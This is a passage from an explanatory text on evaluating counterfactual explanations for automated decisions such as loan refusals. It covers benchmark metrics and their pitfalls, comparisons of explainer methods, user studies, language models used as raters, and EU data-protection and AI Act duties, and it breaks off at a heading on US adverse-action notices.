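Besides validity, distance and the other properties covered so far, benchmarks often report coverage, runtime, instability and discriminative power.

Coverage is the share of cases for which an explainer finds a valid counterfactual. If the user asks for several counterfactuals per case, a benchmark can also report how many the explainer returns.

Runtime is the time an explainer takes to produce an explanation, but some explainers also need preparation. REVISE, for example, has to train an autoencoder before it can explain anything. The training time matters little to a bank that explains thousands of decisions, since it trains the autoencoder only once.

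Instability is the distance between the counterfactuals for a case and those for the most similar case with the same decision. A second version compares the counterfactuals from two runs on the same case. An explainer that often returns nothing can get a misleading score because it leaves few pairs to compare.

Discriminative power measures whether counterfactuals help someone tell approved cases from refused ones. The usual test is a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the kind of stand-in for a person that Mothilal and colleagues used to test DiCE, which copies the decision of the most similar example. Its accuracy on nearby real cases is the score. Suppose the bank tests the refused applicant's counterfactuals on four customers:

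| Customer (income, debt, years) | Bank's decision | Guess from "income 44" | Guess from "income 44" and "debt 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 9, 2 | refused | refused | refused |
| 28, 9, 3 | refused | refused | refused |
| 40, 6, 3 | approved | approved | approved |
| 30, 1, 3 | approved | refused | approved |

"Income 44" scores 75%, because the last customer is more like the refused applicant than like someone who earns 44. Adding "debt 3" raises the score to 100%. An explainer can therefore score higher just by returning more counterfactuals.

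### How failures can improve an average

Most benchmarks average distance and sparsity over the counterfactuals an explainer found. This flatters explainers that often fail, since they tend to fail on the hardest cases. Suppose two explainers return counterfactuals at these distances:

| Applicant | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | none |
| 4 | 3.2 | none |
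| Average of those found | 1.40 | 0.50 |

Explainer B did worse for every applicant, but its average distance is much lower.

*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) gives an extreme example. Of nine explainers tested on recidivism data, a version of Ustun and colleagues' method had the shortest average distance, the fewest changes and the highest discriminative power. But its coverage rounded to 0.00, which with 250 test cases means it succeeded on only one.

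One remedy, used in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021), is to rank the explainers on each case and count a failure as the worst result. Explainer A then comes first for all four applicants. But this lets coverage dominate every other metric. When Mazzine and Martens accepted only realistic counterfactuals, a gradient method called CADEX ranked best overall on distance because it succeeded much more often than the others, although its average distance was three times that of the runner-up.

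A fairer comparison reports coverage separately and compares distances only on cases that both explainers solved. For applicants 1 and 2, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.5. These averages don't show how either explainer performs on hard cases, so they have to be reported alongside coverage.

### The early benchmarks

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, tested 11 methods on three datasets, with a logistic regression model and a neural network for each. No method was best on every measure. Growing Spheres took only about a hundredth of a second per case, but on the income data its counterfactuals averaged nearly four unnecessary changes, compared with about 0.5 for DiCE.

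Mazzine and Martens tested ten algorithms on 22 datasets, with small neural networks as the models. They called a counterfactual realistic if it met three conditions:

- Every number was within the range found in the data.
- Each categorical feature had exactly one value.
- Known relationships held, such as a circle's area matching its radius.

CADEX found valid counterfactuals for 90% of cases but realistic ones for only 66%. No other algorithm found realistic ones for more than 33%, so most algorithms' output would have needed an extra check before use.

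Stępka and colleagues describe a 2022 benchmark as one of the few comparative studies. It used four tabular datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each, and explained 100 test cases per model. Among the library explainers that could return several counterfactuals, only DiCE, brute force and Keane and Smyth's case-based method returned at least 80% of the number requested. Brute force was the only library explainer that took less than a minute on average, because it changed at most two features.

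In the same benchmark, explainers with more plausible counterfactuals tended to have less discriminative power. The two properties may not really conflict, because the most plausible explainers, including CEM, CEGP and Wachter's method, returned only one counterfactual per case, which gives the nearest-neighbour classifier less to learn from.

### CEL: 14 methods on 18 datasets

The benchmark by Furman and colleagues, published in July 2026, covers local, group-wise and global explainers. It includes thirteen datasets for classification and five for regression, where the model predicts a number. They split each dataset into five parts, trained the models on four and explained cases from the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been the test set. All methods explained the same trained models, which for classification were a logistic regression and a neural network, and the results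 are averages over both models.

The main classification results compare seven local explainers:

| Property | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | C-CHVAE and PPCEF, among several with perfect scores | Artelt and Hammer's method, which varied most |
| Proximity | CADEX, then PPCEF and C-CHVAE | Keane and Smyth's method |
| Sparsity | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | |
| Plausibility (log-density) | PPCEF and C-CHVAE | |
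| Average runtime | C-CHVAE (11.7 seconds), then CADEX | CEGP (474 seconds) |

C-CHVAE and PPCEF seem to perform best overall if the number of changes doesn't matter much. PPCEF's plausibility score warrants some caution because the method optimises the same kind of density estimate that the benchmark uses.

The paper's conclusion also ranks Wachter's method among those with the closest counterfactuals and reports a runtime of under a second. But the main classification figure omits Wachter's method, and the text about that figure describes C-CHVAE as the fastest. The ranking needs checking against Wachter's classification results, which may be in the supplementary material.

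For regression, Furman and colleagues asked for counterfactuals that raised the prediction by 20% of the target's range. They conclude that Wachter's method "dominates across all metrics", but they compared it only with CEARM. Both methods missed the requested prediction by about the same amount. Wachter's method gave more plausible counterfactuals and took 7.4 seconds, against 69.5 for CEARM.

Among the global methods, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE (with everyone in one group) produced valid counterfactuals for all or nearly all cases. AReS did so for only 17% of cases on the Adult census data. Furman and colleagues attribute this to AReS looking for one fixed change for everyone. But Rawal and Lakkaraju designed AReS to give different rules to different subgroups, so the implementation or its settings may be partly responsible.

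When AReS succeeded, its counterfactuals were closer to the original cases than those of the other global methods. Among the group-wise methods, T-CREx produced closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE but had very low success rates. Both results could come from averaging over only the easy cases.

Furman and colleagues leave fairness and robustness to later work, and their main metrics do not cover actionability or diversity. A bank that needs advice that stays valid would have to combine their results with a benchmark of robust methods.

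### Why the rankings change

Furman and colleagues rank C-CHVAE third of seven for proximity. But in *RecourseBench*, a benchmark of 27 methods by Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), C-CHVAE had the longest average distance of all the methods in the table on credit data with a neural network. The two benchmarks compared C-CHVAE with different methods and used different settings, and they also measured distance differently.

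**Encoding and distance.** Ahmed and colleagues scaled each number to between 0 and 1, gave each category its own 0-or-1 column and measured the Euclidean distance. Changing only one feature's category switches two columns and gives a distance of √2, or about 1.41, while raising only income from the lowest value in the data to the highest gives a distance of 1. Furman and colleagues instead measured distance separately for numbers and categories, then weighted the two parts by the number of features of each kind. An explainer that changes many categories will therefore look worse in Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark.

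*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists common metrics and points out that all except validity and sparsity depend on a distance function. Changing that function can therefore change how explainers rank on plausibility, diversity and instability, as well as on proximity.

Encoding can also make an explainer's output meaningless. Growing Spheres treats every encoded value as an ordinary number, so it can return a counterfactual in which a person is partly married and partly single. Mazzine and Martens found that it had almost perfect coverage on purely categorical data but was among the worst methods when they required realistic counterfactuals. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reducing each categorical feature to two values, such as "US" and "non-US". This let more methods run but made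 the task easier than a real application with many categories.

**The model.** In Pawelczyk and colleagues' benchmark, Wachter's method succeeded on every case in the income data when the model was a logistic regression, taking 0.03 seconds per case. With a neural network, it succeeded on half and took 15.7 seconds. Ahmed and colleagues found similar drops on recidivism data:

| Method | Valid, linear model | Valid, neural network |
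|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 100% | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 100% |
| Wachter | 100% | 74% |
| CFVAE (uses an autoencoder) | 100% | 38% |
| LARR (a robust method) | 100% | 0% |

LARR can work on neural networks, though. On German credit data, all of its counterfactuals for a neural network were valid, and they stayed valid for a model trained on a corrected version of the data. None of the other six robust methods in that test did as well. Results from one dataset may therefore not hold on another, even with the same type of model.

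**Settings and software.** Tuning every method on every dataset would take too long, so benchmarks mostly use default settings. PROBE, for example, lets the user set how often its advice may fail when people follow it imprecisely. Ahmed and colleagues used the original paper's limit of 35%, but a bank might accept only 5%, which would generally require advising larger changes. In the 2022 benchmark, Wachter's method looked very stable because the software started every search from the original case instead of a random point.

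Implementations of the same method also differ. On the same credit dataset with linear models, DiCE took about 0.3 seconds per case in Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues' benchmark and nearly 6 seconds in Ahmed and colleagues'. For seven of their 27 methods, including Wachter's method, REVISE and FACE, Ahmed and colleagues had neither the original code nor the original data to check their version against, so a low rank can reflect a poor reimplementation.

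Even metrics with the same name can differ. In CARLA, "yNN" is the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours that get the same decision, so higher is better. In RecourseBench, it is the average distance to those neighbours, so lower is better.

### A procedure for choosing

No explainer is best on everything in any of the benchmarks, so a designer should use the benchmarks to shortlist explainers and then test those on the actual model and data. The following procedure avoids most of the problems above.

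1. **Exclude explainers that can't run on the model or the data.** The table below sorts some of the explainers covered earlier by the access they need. The designer should also check the software. Dandl and colleagues note that the available code for MACE and LORE is only meant to reproduce the original experiments, and that the R version of feature tweaking accepts only forests trained with one particular package.
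2. **Fix the hard constraints.** These are the requirements that no other advantage can outweigh, such as validity, fixed features and permitted ranges.
3. **Run several explainers of different types** on a sample of real refusals, and record how often each one fails.
4. **Discard results that break a constraint**, then, as MOC does, those that another result dominates.
5. **Choose among the rest**, either with a formula or by showing people a short list.

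| Access | Explainers that can run |
|---|---|
| Model's outputs only | Growing Spheres, MOC, GeCo, C-CHVAE, LORE |
| Outputs and a set of real cases to build from | NICE, FACE, Keane and Smyth's method |
| Gradients | Wachter's method, DiCE, REVISE, PPCEF |
| Weights of a linear model | Ustun and colleagues' method |
| Trees of an ensemble | OCEAN, CPCF, feature tweaking |

For the last step, Stępka and colleagues use the ideal point method. They form an ideal point from the best value that any remaining candidate achieves on each metric, then choose the candidate closest to that point.

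Suppose five explainers return the following valid counterfactuals for the loan applicant. Implausibility is the bell-curve measure from the section on realism, which is 0 for an income of 50 and a debt of 6. Lower is better in both columns.

| Counterfactual | Distance | Implausibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44 | 1.40 | 5.44 | kept |
| Debt 3 | 1.75 | 18.25 | dominated by income 44 |
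| Income 45.8, debt 7.7 | 2.17 | 1.39 | kept |
| Income 40, debt 6, years 3 | 2.33 | 4.00 | dominated by income 45.8, debt 7.7 |
| Income 50, debt 6 | 3.00 | 0.00 | kept |

The ideal point has a distance of 1.40 and an implausibility of 0. If we scale both metrics to run from 0 to 1 among the three remaining candidates, "income 44" and "income 50, debt 6" are each 1 away from it. "Income 45.8, debt 7.7" is 0.54 away, so the method picks this compromise.

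The method needs no weights from the user, but scaling every metric to the same range treats them all as equally important. If the method measures closeness with L1 distance, it picks the candidate with the best total score. Like MOC, it discards "debt 3". A bank could avoid this by applying the method separately to counterfactuals that change different features.

#### Nine explainers on one case

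Stępka and colleagues tested this approach with nine explainers, including DiCE, FACE, CADEX and Wachter's method. They reran some with different settings and kept intermediate results from others to get more candidates. For one 24-year-old man in the Adult census data, the number of candidates shrank as follows:

| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| All explainers | 82 |
| Valid | 77 |
| No change to race, sex or native country | 59 |
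| Not dominated | 13 |
| Closest to the ideal point | 1 |

The third stage removed 18 candidates, of which 17 changed the man's race and nine changed his native country, for example to France or China.

Across four datasets, checking validity removed 17% of the candidates on average, checking actionability removed 16% of the rest, and discarding dominated candidates removed 83% of those still left. The first two checks are essential, because when Stępka and colleagues left them out, only 24% to 54% of the final counterfactuals were valid, depending on the dataset. An invalid case can probably score well on proximity by staying very close to the original. Discarding dominated candidates didn't improve the final choice, since the ideal point method would not have selected them anyway, but it does make the list short enough for a person to read.

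The combined approach found an actionable counterfactual for every test case in all four datasets. Of the nine explainers, only DiCE did the same. The combined approach was rarely the best on any single metric, but it had the best average rank on every dataset. On the German credit data, its best version had an average rank of 1.86, against 2.71 for Growing Spheres, the best single explainer. However, the approach had itself used four of the seven metrics in the ranking, three to choose its answer and the fourth, actionability, as a filter.

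To allow for different priorities, Stępka and colleagues also tried 136 ways of weighting proximity, closeness to real cases and discriminative power, which they define as the share of neighbours with the same decision. On the Adult data, the combined approach was best for about 85% of the weightings. It lost mainly when one metric had nearly all the weight. A designer who cares about only one property can therefore save time by running only the explainer that is best at it.

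For the 24-year-old, the final counterfactual changed only his capital gains, from 0 to 17,327. It passed every check, but few people who work 30 hours a week could produce a gain that large. The constraints in the second step should therefore limit how much each feature can change, and also list the features that can't change at all.

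## Testing whether counterfactuals help people

A program can check that "income 44" is valid, sparse and close to real cases, but not whether the refused applicant understands it or can use it. That takes an experiment with people. Researchers have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- **satisfaction**, whether people say the explanation is good
- **prediction**, whether they can tell what the model will decide in new cases
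- **success**, whether they manage to change the outcome

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an applicant may be pleased with "income 44" but mistake it for a general rule.

### Five gaps in the evidence

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods and found five deficits in how researchers had evaluated them:

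1. **Few user studies.** Of 117 papers, 36 (31%) included one, and only 25 tested the method that the paper proposed.
2. **Untested ideas of plausibility.** Designers decide by intuition what makes a counterfactual plausible, then measure that same property. A method built to stay close to the data, for example, gets credit for staying close to the data.
3. **No agreed level of sparsity.** Some papers aimed for one or two changed features and others for 8 to 30, with little evidence about what people can take in.
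4. **Little reporting of coverage.** Only 22% of the methods came with figures on how often they produce an acceptable counterfactual.
5. **Few comparisons.** Only 40 of the 100 methods had any comparative test, and only seven had one with users.

The 7% figure is the share of methods that researchers have compared with another method in tests on people, though some later papers cite it as the share tested on people at all. The last two deficits mostly concern computed evaluations, and the newer benchmarks have partly fixed them.

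More recently, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They started from every paper with keywords related to explainability or interpretability, a much broader group than papers on counterfactual methods, so the low percentage doesn't show that testing has collapsed since 2021.

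### What psychology predicts

Much of the enthusiasm for counterfactuals comes from psychology. Counterfactuals answer the "why P rather than Q?" questions that Miller found people usually ask. Ruth Byrne argues that a counterfactual makes people think about two possibilities, what happened and what could have happened. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites eye-tracking evidence for this, in which people who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several.

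Thinking about two possibilities may help people work out what caused a decision, but it also takes effort. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues review, people were slower and less accurate when reasoning about how a change would affect a system's output than when predicting the output.

These findings suggest that people will easily understand the form of "With an income of 44 you would have got the loan", but they are much weaker evidence on whether the sentence will teach anyone how the bank's model works. The research mostly concerns counterfactuals that people think up themselves about events they understand, such as accidents. People tend to change recent, unusual or controllable events and rarely change continuous quantities such as time or speed, whereas an explainer changes whatever the model is sensitive to, which is often a continuous quantity. Counterfactuals also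 aren't people's usual form of explanation. When people reflect on an imagined bad event, they come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts.

The psychology literature also has no settled definition of a plausible counterfactual. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, find that "plausible" mainly means either similar to what really happened or likely given what the person knows. The first meaning favours the closest counterfactual, and the second favours one that resembles real cases.

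### Whether people can predict the model

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal explanations using a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app based its decisions on units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. In a training phase, 127 participants guessed the app's decision for 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. One group also learned what would have changed the decision, such as drinking 3 units instead of 4. A second group got a cause ("because he drank 4 units"), and a control group got only a description ("John is over the limit"). In a testing phase, everyone judged 40 new people without feedback.

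| Group | Correct predictions (both phases) | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Guessing between "over" and "under" would give about 50% accuracy. The counterfactual group was reliably more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than two correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ reliably from either.

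Psychologists often express such differences as d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Warren and colleagues give d = 0.22 for the gain in accuracy, although their averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.6. The counterfactual and causal groups differed more in their opinions, with d = 0.76 for satisfaction and 0.88 for trust, but neither group differed reliably from the people who got no explanation. The experiment is therefore at least as strong evidence that people disliked the causal explanations as that they liked the counterfactuals.

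Improvement between the two phases also depended on the feature. Whichever explanation they had seen, participants got better at judging cases by gender and stomach fullness, but not by units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues suggest that how many values a feature can take may matter more than whether it is a category or a number. Either way, a loan applicant may learn more from "get a guarantor" than from "income 44".

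Other experiments have found less benefit. Warren and colleagues describe one by van der Waa and colleagues, in which a simulated app advised people with diabetes on insulin. Participants who saw contrastive rules were more confident than the control group that they understood the system, but they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Measuring only how well participants felt they understood the system would have missed both problems.

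*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment on house prices that also did not confirm the benefits of ordinary counterfactuals. Participants saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with a single value, or one with a range of values. They estimated the real price of a house and the AI's prediction. Estimating a price is harder than choosing between two answers, and most people already have ideas about what makes a house expensive, so one counterfactual may have added little.

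*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) found only a handful of user studies on counterfactuals for images, most of them weak. Goyal and colleagues, who swap regions between bird photos, tested 26 people. Their accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactual explanations and 71.1% without them, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In a much larger study, 1,150 people drew objects for a program to recognise. When it failed, seeing similar drawings of the same object helped them understand the system, but seeing drawings of other objects, which served as counterfactuals, did not.

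### Whether people can change the outcome

The closest thing to a test of success is Kuhl and colleagues' Alien Zoo, a game in which players feed a pack of aliens a mixture of five plants and try to make the pack grow. They don't know that growth depends on the amount of plant 2, which works only with certain amounts of plant 4 or plant 5. After every second round, the game shows players their last two choices and, for each, a counterfactual choice that would have worked better.

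One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to come from the model's training data. By the last two of the 12 rounds, the players who saw the closest counterfactuals had clearly larger packs (d = 0.69 and 1.10), although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible ones to help more. In a separate experiment with the same game, players who saw the closest counterfactuals also did better than players who saw no explanation.

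The two groups rated their explanations about equally, and neither was better at naming the plants that mattered. On average, players got about three of the five plants right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Players can do well in this game by copying the suggested changes without understanding why they work. That would be enough for a loan applicant, who only needs to get approved, but an auditor needs to understand how the model makes decisions.

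The result probably doesn't carry over to every explainer that aims for realism. Players knew nothing about alien diets, so they couldn't tell a normal mixture from an odd one, whereas a loan applicant knows that nobody has spent 60 years in one job. Kuhl and colleagues also excluded 26 of their 100 participants for careless answers and similar problems, 16 from the plausible group and 10 from the other, which may have affected the comparison. Players could also change a mixture of leaves in seconds, but a loan applicant may need a year to get a raise. None of the experiments described here followed people who acted on advice about a real decision.

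### What people change when they make their own

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce counterfactuals instead of judging them. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, such as a 5 that it had labelled as a 3. The students edited each image to help the network label it correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Five more people did the same task with 30 misclassified doodles.

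Delaney and colleagues then ran Wachter's method, CEM, CEGP and REVISE on the same images. Even when trying to change as little as possible, people changed the digits far more than every method except REVISE, whose changes were similar in size. The human versions were much clearer examples of the right digit. When the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network, its average confidence in the new label was 94% for the human versions and between 33% and 66% for the machine ones. When the network had misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the programs altered a few pixels.

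Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble a typical member of the other class, but their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the students never chose between explanations. The students also couldn't have found the smallest change that would change the network's classification, since they didn't know where its decision boundary was. They were asked to repair a drawing, and drawing a better 5 is the obvious way to repair a bad one.

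This doesn't contradict the Alien Zoo result, because the smallest change is useful only if people can recognise it as a change. A player can easily see that a counterfactual has one more leaf of plant 2, but a change to a few pixels may be invisible.

### Whether people find them satisfying

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure because researchers can just ask people, but what people prefer doesn't always match what designers optimise. Keane and colleagues describe experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with only one. This supports Keane and Smyth's decision to accept two changes, but not the common assumption that fewer changes are always better.

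In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of counterfactuals with computed metrics. They used CEGP to generate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated some of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

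Of seven metrics, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to real cases, only the trust score was reliably related to the combined rating across all 85. The trust score compares a case's distance from its own class with its distance from the nearest other class. Its correlation with the rating was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. The correlations for the other metrics were all between -0.1 and 0.1. Combining metrics barely helped, and most of the models that Liedeker and colleagues trained to predict the ratings did worse than guessing the average.

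Some patterns were stronger within individual topics than on average, and they differed by topic. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive ones for obesity. However, the printed rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so the signs of the correlations support this conclusion only if the researchers reversed the scale first. With at most 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could detect only strong relationships. Individual raters also agreed little with each other, which limits how well any metric could match their ratings.

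A metric can better predict which counterfactuals people will choose if it accounts for what they value. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a two-day study in which 43 people chose between counterfactuals with different strengths. A metric designed around users' preferences correctly predicted their choices 84% of the time.

Another approach is to ask people for several ratings and see which ones correlate with satisfaction. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, built the CounterEval dataset for this purpose. It has 30 counterfactuals based on explainers' output, some of them edited to be deliberately good or bad. In one, a 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week has to get a bachelor's degree to earn above the average. 206 people recruited through Prolific, a site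 for online studies, rated all 30 for satisfaction and seven other qualities.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) found that the seven qualities together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility and trust mattered most. Each extra point on either, on a six-point scale, was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. The other five qualities alone accounted for 58% of the variation. Participants with medical or machine-learning experience had different rating patterns from the rest.

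The finding that feasibility matters fits the case for actionable advice, but the questions may explain part of the result. "Satisfaction" meant agreeing that the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and "trust" meant believing that the changes would bring about that outcome, so the two questions were almost the same. Trust in this sense can also be misplaced, for example if an applicant forgets that a new job resets their years in the job to 0.

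### Language models as raters

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so Domnich and colleagues also trained language models to reproduce the CounterEval ratings. They averaged the ratings for each counterfactual on each quality, which gave 240 values, and sorted these into low, medium and high, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | No training on the ratings | After training | After training, new counterfactuals |
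|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | not trained | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 85% | 81% |

The last column is the fairest test because it uses counterfactuals that were new to the models. In the column before it, the models had already seen ratings of other qualities for the same counterfactuals, and ratings of different qualities tend to correlate. On the new counterfactuals, the larger Llama model reached 88% for satisfaction but only 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust. The test set had only six counterfactuals, so each of these figures is based on six averaged ratings, scored over four runs.

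Averages also hide disagreement between people. When Domnich and colleagues trained the model on one person's ratings at a time, it matched the ratings of three of the four people about 90% of the time, but those of the fourth only 66% of the time.

Other researchers have used language models in place of human participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) repeated a user study on counterfactual and causal explanations this way and reached most of the original conclusions, though the results varied with the model and the set-up. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested whether models that handle both text and images reproduce the human ranking of counterfactual first, causal second and no explanation last. Matching that order is weak evidence by itself, because three conditions have only six possible orders. A model's training data may also have included descriptions of the original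 study.

The models that Domnich and colleagues used are far behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may predict people's ratings better. The main risk would remain that designers start optimising explanations for the model's ratings. Domnich and colleagues warn that explanations could come to match what the model rates highly instead of helping people, and that the model could repeat the biases of the people who supplied the ratings. They recommend using such models to supplement human studies, not replace them. Researchers could sensibly use them to screen out obviously bad counterfactuals before an experiment. Even a model that predicted people's ratings perfectly would measure only satisfaction, and the insulin experiment shows how little satisfaction can reveal about understanding.

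### How to design a test

**The task** should match what people will use the explanation for. A bank might want to test three different things:

| Question | Task | Objective measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do loan officers understand the model? | Predict its decisions on new applicants, without explanations | Share of correct predictions |
| Do loan officers notice its mistakes? | Accept or overrule decisions, some of them wrong | Share of wrong decisions overruled |
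| Can applicants act on the advice? | Plan changes they could make within a year | Share of plans that lead to approval |

For the third task, the bank should work out each plan's side effects before running the new application through the model. Otherwise it would count "take a job that pays 44" as a success. Ratings of satisfaction and trust are still worth collecting, but separately, so the bank can see whether people feel more confident without performing better.

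The control group should do the same task but see only the model's decision. Many studies have no other comparison group, so they can show whether a counterfactual is better than no explanation, but not whether it is better than a simpler one. Researchers can test this by adding a group that gets a causal explanation or a rival explainer's counterfactuals. It also helps to include a group that gets an uninformative explanation of similar length, in case any explanation makes people try harder.

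**The number of participants** a test needs depends on the size of the effect. If each person contributes one score, a test needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5), and about 325 for an effect of 0.22. Measuring each person repeatedly can reduce these numbers. *For Better or Worse* (2023), which also used the Alien Zoo, calculated that 40 people per group would be enough to detect a medium effect over many rounds. Delaney and colleagues criticise a study of image explanations that divided 20 experts among ten groups, so the result for each method came from two people. Researchers should also decide in advance whom to exclude, as Kuhl and colleagues did.

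**A stake in the decision** is the hardest part to provide. Most of these participants were online workers or students judging imaginary cases. Kuhl and colleagues paid players $4, plus a $2 bonus for the ten best. A bonus gives people a reason to concentrate, but it doesn't put them in the position of someone who needs a loan and has to choose between taking a second job and selling the car.

A bank could test that by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either its usual letter or the same letter with a counterfactual, then counting how many in each group got a loan within a year and how many of those repaid it. The count should include everyone who received a letter, since looking only at people who reapplied would leave out those who found the advice impossible to follow. After the test, the bank could also send counterfactuals to the group that got the usual letter, recalculated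 for their current circumstances and the current model.

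## Disclosing counterfactuals: legal duties, misuse and unequal costs

A bank may put counterfactuals in its refusal letters partly to meet a legal duty. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and a counterfactual can supply part of that explanation. US law requires lenders to state the main reasons for a refusal, but not what would have changed the decision.

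### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. In most such cases, they can also demand human review and contest the decision. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding.

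Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman thought it did, while Wachter and her co-authors thought it didn't. Selbst and Powles thought the question was badly framed, because the rights taken together required explanations in practice.

Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed counterfactuals as something firms could offer beyond what they believed the GDPR required. They argued that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions by identifying key variables behind those decisions (quoted in Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*).

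The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment disclosed a score suggesting that her credit was very good, and explained only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision was made and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data the firm used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough.

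The Court also came close to endorsing counterfactuals. It said the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The ruling allows counterfactuals without requiring them, and national courts still have to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough.

"Income 44" might not be, because it doesn't show that the bank also used debt and years in the job. A bank would be safer listing all the data it used and giving several counterfactuals. It should also check that each one is valid, since an invalid one wouldn't describe the procedure the bank applied.

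Listing the data also helps the applicant find mistakes, which a counterfactual can't do. Suppose the bank has recorded a debt of 10, but the applicant owes only 3. With the correct figure they would already have the loan, but the counterfactual "income 44" is valid for the recorded case and would lead them to seek a raise. The Court treated checking the data as a separate matter, covered by the right to see one's own personal data.

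A firm can't refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

The right can apply even when a person or another company makes the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the right may not apply.

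### The EU's AI Act and credit rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. People seriously affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness. A counterfactual can explain a main element of a decision, such as income, but not the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could have overruled it.

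It is unclear whether refused applicants can rely on Article 86 yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The amended article doesn't settle whether a system can count as high-risk for Article 86 before then, so a bank refusing loans in December 2026 should treat the GDPR as the firmer duty.

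Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that this may limit the article's practical effect. For consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, so interpretations of the GDPR are a useful guide to it.

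A clear explanation should also prevent obvious misreadings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives the example of an applicant who assumes that a counterfactual will still be valid when she is two years older. If it won't be, the letter should say so.

### US adverse-action notices

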